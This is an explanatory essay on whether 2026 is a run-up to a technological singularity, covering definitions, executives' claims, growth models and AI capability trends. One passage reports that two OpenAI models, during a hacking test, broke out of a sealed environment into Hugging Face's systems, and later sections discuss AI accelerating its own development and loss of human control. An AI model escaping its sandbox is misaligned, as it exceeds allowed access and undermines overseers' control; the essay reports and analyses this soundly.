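# Is the present era a pre-singularity phase? The evidence for and against accelerating change

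## What would a "pre-singularity phase" be, and who says it has begun?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control, usually because machines have begun to improve themselves. A pre-singularity phase would be the run-up to such a period. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for most of the time since then it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 it appeared in company podcasts and investor letters. The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) firms said that the singularity had begun or was close, and some researchers replied that these executives were misusing the word or had never defined it.

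People disagree about the facts, but also about what "singularity" means. Writers have used the word for change that keeps getting faster, for machines that design better machines, and for a point beyond which nobody can forecast. Any one of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

### Three meanings of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting off to infinity. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend, one of the founders of modern computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them.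 That sentence is the whole record of the conversation, and it is Ulam's report, not a quotation from von Neumann. It concerns accelerating change in general and does not mention intelligent machines. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who charts historical milestones to argue that change has been speeding up for a very long time, is the best-known later writer to use the word in this sense.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the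 first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument shows that this feedback loop could exist but not how strong it would be, since each improvement might be harder to make than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, focused on what people could foresee. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first use of the idea in print to a magazine column of January 1983, but the version that spread was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In it, he adopted Good's loop and argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, human models of the future stop working. He called the point at which people must discard those models the singularity. It could arrive through a single computer, a large network together with its users, an intimate link between people and machines,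 or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also noted that von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A reader in 2026 could accept every claim about the speed of AI progress and still conclude that it was producing the glut Vinge described rather than a singularity.

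### The run-up as Vinge described it

Vinge's paper is also the earliest full account of a preliminary phase. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the remaining truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the often-predicted technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would spread ever faster, and radical ones would soon be commonplace. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. Science-fiction writers, whose work depends on extrapolation, already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he thought people in other creative fields would encounter it too. He also expected discussion of the singularity to spread until the notion was ordinary.

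Some of these symptoms are stronger evidence than others. Economists can measure unemployment, though they argue about its causes. Cheap communication would make ideas travel faster with or without superhuman machines, and Vinge joked that the effect might be his imagination failing with age. The spread of the word "singularity" is the weakest sign, because a company can make a notion commonplace by advertising it.

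Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was on the way. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate design work that had grown too complex. The world would have very powerful machines but nothing that ever "woke up", and the period would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. This description makes his forecast testable. The paper is less helpful on timing. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the decisive changes might follow within months or days, so a calm year just before the event would be consistent with his view.

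### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, made the year's first such claim in early January, when he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to a black hole's event horizon, a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). At the end of that month, while a social network for AI bots was attracting attention, he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity (El Cronista, 2026). Musk announced the singularity four times in eleven months, the later times in response to the news, and never stated a criterion for it. His record on a related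 prediction is poor. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across the board) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

The remark that drew most comment came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in late July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken out of a sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so many people took the remark to be about machines escaping control. Altman had presented a milder picture in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which argued for a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine.

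Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that to him the word "singularity" "means the era that we're in". McDowell (2026) records him predicting at Stanford that, ten years from now, people will realise they were standing in those foothills.

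The fullest statement came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as a time when AI systems drastically speed up scientific and technical progress, so that people struggle to keep up, and he says that evidence from this year convinced him it has begun. His evidence is AI contributions to open problems in mathematics, to the design of viruses and drug candidates, and to the running of laboratory equipment. But although he says that the singularity "is here", he also says that the pace of science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. By his own definition, he is describing something closer to a pre-singularity phase than to the singularity itself.

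*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they granted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity "made up", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Clark all lead or helped to found companies that raise money on the promise of AI, and Musk's January statement coincided with a $20 billion funding round for xAI.

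### The objections

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tested the available definitions himself. He argued that technology has not accelerated beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He also argued that people have not merged with computers and can still see some way into the future. To assess whether Good's machine had arrived, he listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counted at most two that current systems could do.

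Some of this has become outdated since July. Clark has now offered a definition, and OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical papers in October, after Marcus made his count. Marcus also concedes more about control than he seems to intend, since he adds that companies could stop but don't, mainly out of greed. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would have this effect, because each advance brings such a large advantage that anyone who forbids it merely lets somebody else get there first. An off switch gives people little control if nobody will use it, and whether anybody would use it depends on firms and governments and can't be settled by how the models are designed.

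By contrast, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that the term has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, too fast for people to predict or control. They say current systems do neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and making a smarter one takes a new training run that people start. They also argue that machines cannot "surpass" people in general, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them.

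The point about fixed settings is true of the models they describe, but it supports their case less than they want. Good's machine designs a *better machine* rather than rewriting itself while running, so a model with frozen settings that did most of the work of building its successor would satisfy his description. The strong part of their case is that people still start and steer each round, which researchers can measure. If the comparison makes no sense, as the ladder argument holds, then half of their definition cannot be tested, and "not yet" is no better supported than "already".

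The simplest objection comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In the same article, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believes the threshold has been met, given that Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Rapid progress can also be steady rather than accelerating, and telling the two apart takes a little arithmetic.

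### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities start at 100 and reach 200 after ten years. The linear one gains the same amount every year. The exponential one gains the same percentage every year. The hyperbolic one gains a percentage that rises as the quantity grows.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
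| Year 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| Year 19 | 290 | 373 | 2,000 |
| Year 20 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |
| Time for first doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Time for second doubling | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Time for third doubling | 40 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, so infinitely many fit into 20 years. Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, so the date such a formula yields is best read as the latest time by which the pattern has to break. The exponential column grows without limit but is finite at every date. At year 5 the hyperbolic quantity is the lowest of the three, so the early stretch of a curve can be a poor guide to its type.

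One equation covers all three cases. If x is the level of the quantity, its growth per year is k·xᵖ, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. When p = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. When p = 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time, and the hyperbolic column has p = 2. When p is between 0 and 1, feedback makes the yearly gains bigger, but the percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good's argument gives a reason to think that p is above 0 for machines that design machines. An explosion requires p to be above 1, and whether it is that high is an empirical question.

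Musk and Amodei call AI progress "exponential", which strictly means that its doubling time is constant. Such growth may be very fast, but whether it also counts as acceleration can depend on how the chart is drawn. On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, a quantity that goes from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800 in successive decades bends sharply upwards, because the gains are 100, then 200, then 400. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same steady growth of 7.2% a year forms a straight line. Both charts are accurate, but the "knee" of the ordinary curve is not a turning point in history, since it moves if the chart is redrawn to end ten years earlier or later. A hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps falling, bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so a falling doubling time is much better evidence of acceleration than a steep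 graph.

Test scores are also difficult to interpret because they have no natural unit. Whether a rise from 40 to 60 points is as large an improvement as a rise from 60 to 80 depends on which questions are on the test, and another equally reasonable scoring rule can make progress that seemed to be speeding up seem to be slowing down.

A real trend in AI model release dates can easily suggest a false singularity. Shivam, using data compiled by Forbes, reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from one frontier model to the next, then 186, then 73. Each gap is roughly 0.4 times the one before. If that ratio held, the next gaps would be 29, 12 and 5 days, with infinitely many releases within about seven weeks. The actual gaps averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. Version numbers are also partly a marketing decision, as the article notes, so more frequent releases need not mean faster progress.

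### A working definition

To call the present "pre-singularity" is to predict that a singularity will follow, just as 1938 was a pre-war year only because war came in 1939. Hassabis makes the same prediction when he describes the present as foothills. No measurement made in 2026 can directly confirm it, but people can check whether the present has the features that a run-up to a singularity would need. Each of the three older meanings of "singularity" supplies one such feature.

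- The rate of change is rising. On a measure and a scale chosen beforehand, the percentage growth rate goes up or, what comes to the same thing, the doubling time gets shorter. Fast but steady growth does not qualify.
- A feedback loop drives the rise. The technology itself speeds up its own improvement, and the speed-up is more than extra money, chips or staff would explain.
- Prediction or control is weakening. Forecasts in the affected fields stop being useful sooner than they used to, or the people and institutions in charge lose some of their ability to steer or stop what is happening.

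Each of these three features has a familiar explanation when it occurs alone. An investment boom can raise the rate of change for some years, until the money runs out. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Vinge could already point to this loop in 1993, and it left people in charge of the results. Wars and pandemics can make forecasts fail even when machines play no part. A pre-singularity phase would need all three features at once, with the loop causing the acceleration and the acceleration causing the loss of foresight or control.

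## Has technological change been speeding up over the long run?

A rising rate of change has the longest record of the three features of a pre-singularity phase. Nobody can count technology directly, so researchers studying thousands of years count people, economic output or important inventions, all of which depend on it. All three counts show an enormous speed-up over the past ten thousand years. But economists who study the last century and a half in rich countries, where the data are much better, mostly report steady growth or a slowdown.

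### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) explained the speed-up with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When farming improves, more children survive, and the population grows until the average person is back at subsistence. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that an invention takes no more work to create if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. A world with twice as many people therefore produces twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them.

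Together these assumptions create a loop in which people produce ideas, ideas make it possible to feed more people, and those people produce more ideas. Technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population keeps pace with technology, so the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. A population ten times as large should grow ten times as fast in percentage terms. This is hyperbolic growth, with p = 2 in the expression k·xᵖ.

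Kremer compared the prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. The population's doubling time at these rates fell from at least roughly 95,000 years to about 1,900, then 950, then 35. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

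The older population figures are rough, but Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If historians undercount the population in one period, growth into the next looks too fast, so a low population appears alongside high growth, the reverse of what he found. A harder problem is that many things rose together over those millennia, so the correlation alone cannot show that population was the cause.

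Kremer found a better test in regions that had lost contact with one another. Belgium can use ideas from anywhere, so its small population does not hold it back, but an isolated region has only its own ideas. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. When Europeans restored contact after 1492, the regions' technological ranking matched their ranking by land area, and so presumably by early population. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The four inhabited regions would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. This evidence is suggestive, but four cases are very few, and the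 Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

### The doomsday equation

Kremer drew on an older and odder paper. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Animals compete for food as their numbers grow, they reasoned, but people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

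N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The bracket gives the years left until "doomsday", and as it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity. The statistical margin on the date was about five and a half years either way. The exact day, von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he used the equation to draw attention to population growth and did not believe that the population would become infinite.

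For 1960 the bracket is 66.87, which becomes 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people, compared with about 3.0 billion counted. For 2020 the bracket is 6.87, which becomes 6.74, and the formula gives 26.6 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 7.8 billion. The table extends the comparison, using Kremer's population figures up to 1990.

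| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated or counted (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades after the paper came out, world population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby wrote about this in *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, notes that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. Population began to fall below the predicted level only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

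The formula had to fail eventually. It requires population to grow by 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.5% a year in 1960 but 14% in 2020. At 14%, more than half of all women of childbearing age would have to give birth every year. Growth began to slow long before it neared any biological limit, because people chose to have fewer children. Kremer's fuller model includes this change, known as the demographic transition. Once technology improves faster than population can catch up, incomes rise, and at high incomes parents have smaller families, so the new ideas people produce no longer lead to more people.

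Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one way to do it. IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 figure. Most of the world reached that level without such taxes, although population is still growing because people live longer and earlier generations were so large. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says the error was to treat temporary demographic conditions as a universal law.

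The law doesn't fit all of the past population record, either. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and found that the steep hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth was already speeding up before 1700, but so slowly that only about 0.8 billion people would be alive today if it had stayed on the same path. He attributes the change around 1700 to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels.

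### One curve or a series of jumps

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described the history of world economic output as a sequence of separate growth modes. The hunting economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900, and the industrial economy every 15. Growth within each mode was exponential, and nearly all the acceleration came in the two transitions between modes. If another transition raised the growth rate by the same factor as the last one, about 60, the world economy would double every three months. If it matched the earlier transition, from hunting to farming, the economy would double in under three weeks.

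Two past transitions provide little basis for predicting a third. But if Hanson is right that growth is steady within each mode, people looking for a pre-singularity phase can infer almost nothing from steady growth today about whether a jump is coming.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) tried to fit a single curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his data, output rises from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. His model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, but adds random shocks to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which can alter the timing. In one of twenty simulated histories, output goes to infinity before 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for output going to infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance in the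 model that this never happens is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

We can't judge from that last number whether the model is right. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data up to a given year and comparing its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the Industrial Revolution was too abrupt to fit his curve or Yakovenko's. The four most recent output figures, all since 1990, were lower than the model predicted. Growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than we would expect from the earlier record.

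The early output data also add little to the population data, because before about 1800 they are largely derived from population estimates. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and Hanson's series uses population growth to fill in years without income figures. Roodman quotes the demographic historians McEvedy and Jones acknowledging that they occasionally guessed at their ancient estimates.

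Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over long periods, and that the steady growth of the last century may be the exception, rather than as a forecast. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that an explosion can lead to a collapse when the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. His work is therefore much stronger evidence for a wide range of possible futures than for an explosion on a particular date.

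### Kurzweil's milestones

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolving systems, including technology, change at an exponentially increasing rate. He argues that each advance supplies tools for making the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he supports this with a chart of major steps in biological and technological evolution. It plots the time between each step and the next against how long ago the step happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

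The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that a line on such a chart can't be extended, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show future dates. The chart only shows that change accelerated in the past.

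Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, took the objection further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that on a chart of this type, the singularity always falls at the time the chart is drawn. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

The way people choose milestones can produce such a line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian picks five events from the last hundred years, five from the rest of the last thousand, and five from the rest of the last ten thousand. The gaps between events then grow roughly in proportion to how long ago they happened, and the points form a straight line even if important inventions came at a constant rate. Real lists probably lean this way, because older records are scarcer and recent inventions still seem important. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled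 one of the lists Kurzweil uses, criticizes these charts and argues that the same data could be the lower half of an S-curve, which levels off. Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists by different compilers and got a similar pattern from all of them, so his own choice of events doesn't explain the pattern, but a bias shared by all fifteen compilers still could.

Kelly's objection is less damaging to the population work, where the date is calculated from the data and does not have to be the present. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that Charlemagne, using their formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, when it was still more than a thousand years away. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

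Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed with Kelly that the "knee" of an exponential is no turning point, and said that by "singularity" he meant a horizon that is difficult to see past, not a point of infinity. As an example, he wrote that when the early internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but ten years later the same doubling, from 10 million to 20 million, affected everybody. Steady growth can have sudden effects like this without the growth rate rising. In a 2026 exchange with readers, a reply apparently by Kelly accepts that society could reorganise itself abruptly at any time, regardless of the growth curves.

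Kurzweil claimed that at the pace of the year 2000, all of the twentieth century's progress would have taken only twenty years. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues the arithmetic, with the next equal amount taking fourteen years, the one after that seven, and so on until the result becomes absurd. On that schedule, the years from 2000 to 2021 brought twice as much progress as the twentieth century, which people can now compare with their experience.

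### The case for a slowdown

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed daily life more than any other period. An American household of 1870 carried its own water and lit its rooms with candles or oil lamps. By 1970 a household typically had electricity, plumbing, a telephone, a refrigerator and a car, and doctors had antibiotics. Many of these changes, such as getting running water, can happen only once. Gordon argues that progress since 1970 has been quick in entertainment, communication and computing but modest in most other areas.

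By Gordon's figures, growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1920 to 2.8% between 1920 and 1970, then fell to 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Critics reply that such statistics miss the value of free digital services. Gordon answers that they missed even more in the earlier period, when nobody recorded the full worth of clean water or of a child who survived infancy. He seems right about the direction of the error, but nobody can measure its size well enough to settle the matter.

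Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argues that America grew rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children who had not yet had much schooling, and the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By the 1970s the country had used up most of these advantages, and median family income began to grow more slowly. Cowen thinks new technology could end this plateau, so a later burst of growth would not refute his argument.

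*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a convenient test because the growth rate stayed nearly constant for decades. Maintaining that rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

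This result depends on counting progress in percentages. Over about forty years of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times, a two-million-fold increase. If progress means transistors added, each researcher now achieves more than a hundred thousand times as much as in the early 1970s. There is a good reason to use percentages, since economists measure growth that way and living standards depend on it. Measured that way, sustaining the same speed has come to require much more research effort, but chips themselves kept improving at that speed throughout.

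### Why both can be right

The two sides measure different things. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman look at the size of the world's population or economy over thousands of years. Gordon and Cowen look at output per hour or family income in one leading country over a few generations. The world total can also grow quickly while the leading countries slow down, because poorer countries such as China are catching up by adopting technology that already exists.

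A single equation can produce both patterns. Kremer takes it from earlier work by Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the study of research productivity:

growth rate of technology = g × N / A^(1−φ)

N is the number of people who might invent something, g is how productive each of them is, and A is the level of technology already reached. φ (phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. If φ is 1, the same number of people can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If φ is below 1, each further percentage point of growth becomes harder as A rises, so steady growth needs a steadily growing number of inventors. With φ at 0.5, for example, the number of inventors must grow by 1% a year to keep technology growing by 2% a year. The Moore's law figures are what one would expect if φ is below 1.

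The rising difficulty of finding new ideas did not prevent acceleration in the past. When better technology still led to a larger population, the number of inventors could grow at an increasing rate, enough to outweigh that difficulty. Kremer shows that even if φ is 0, so that each invention adds only a fixed amount to the level of technology, population would still grow faster than exponentially. After the demographic transition, better technology stopped leading to a larger population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, argues that the most plausible models are those in which ideas get harder to find, and that these models give no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses the demographic transition to explain why world output accelerated over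 ten thousand years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

The long record shows that acceleration has happened before and suggests that it depended on turning extra output into more inventors. Rich countries have since kept growing by moving a larger share of their people into research, which they cannot do indefinitely. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the present one need not be permanent. If machines could invent, people could again turn extra output into more researchers, this time by building more machines instead of having more children. Whether the old acceleration would then resume depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

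## Are AI systems improving faster than they used to?

For machines to supply the extra inventors that growing populations once did, AI systems would have to become good at difficult work, and in a pre-singularity phase they would have to improve at a rising rate. AI systems are clearly better than they were a year ago, but it is harder to tell whether they improved more in the past year than in the year before, because test scores have no natural unit. Researchers have therefore built two scales on which steady progress forms a straight line and acceleration makes the line steeper.

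### How the two main yardsticks work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Most models have taken only some of the tests, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch deals with this much as exam boards do. It assumes that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and that

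expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success (the share right divided by the share wrong) by the same factor. If the ECI rises in a straight line over time, those odds therefore grow exponentially.

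METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses working time instead. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software and research, and record or estimate how long a skilled person takes over each one. They have a model attempt them all and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A horizon of one week means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that would take a person a week. It does not mean that the model works for a week, or that anyone can rely on it to finish a week's work.

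### A step up in 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch update, with data to 1 September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

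Progress between particular models is less even. The best score rose by about 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and by about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. Three models are weak evidence of a second acceleration, and GPT-5 may have been a modest release. The average from o1 to Astra is 14 points a year, the same as Epoch's longer trend.

Improvement accelerated in 2024, when the rate nearly doubled, but the rate has stayed roughly level since. In the growth equation k·xᵖ, a single step like this is an increase in k, while a singularity requires p above 1. A better training method can raise k once, and companies began training models to reason at length around that time. Continuing acceleration would require further steps, and there may have been one since.

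### A second step at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. That is close to Epoch's figure for the whole industry, which suggests that the two scales are roughly comparable. Together they would give rates of about 8, then 15, then 29 points a year, with the increases about eighteen months apart.

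If that pattern is real, it is much better evidence of continuing acceleration than the 2024 step alone. However, the latest rate comes from one company, Anthropic, and depends on three models it has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule this out. When dprkay redrew the chart with different selections of models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. That would still be acceleration, but part of the apparent doubling would be a one-off gain.

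METR put the true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can redraw the chart of scores, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore mostly cannot judge how convincing that evidence was.

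Epoch's index of public models shows no doubling over the same months. Companies release their models some time after they finish training them, so a recent speed-up would appear in the index late. If Anthropic's internal trend is typical of the industry, the public frontier should rise clearly faster than 16 points a year during 2027.

### Doubling times depend on the starting date

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, minutes, so its doubling time should be easier to interpret. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks, up from 170. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit starts.

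| Fit begins in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Hyperbolic growth would produce shorter doubling times in fits that start later, but so would a single speed-up in 2024 followed by a steady pace. All three fits run to the end of 2025, so the later a fit starts, the more weight it gives to the fast recent period. A fit from 2019 averages slow years with fast ones, while a fit from 2024 leaves the slow years out.

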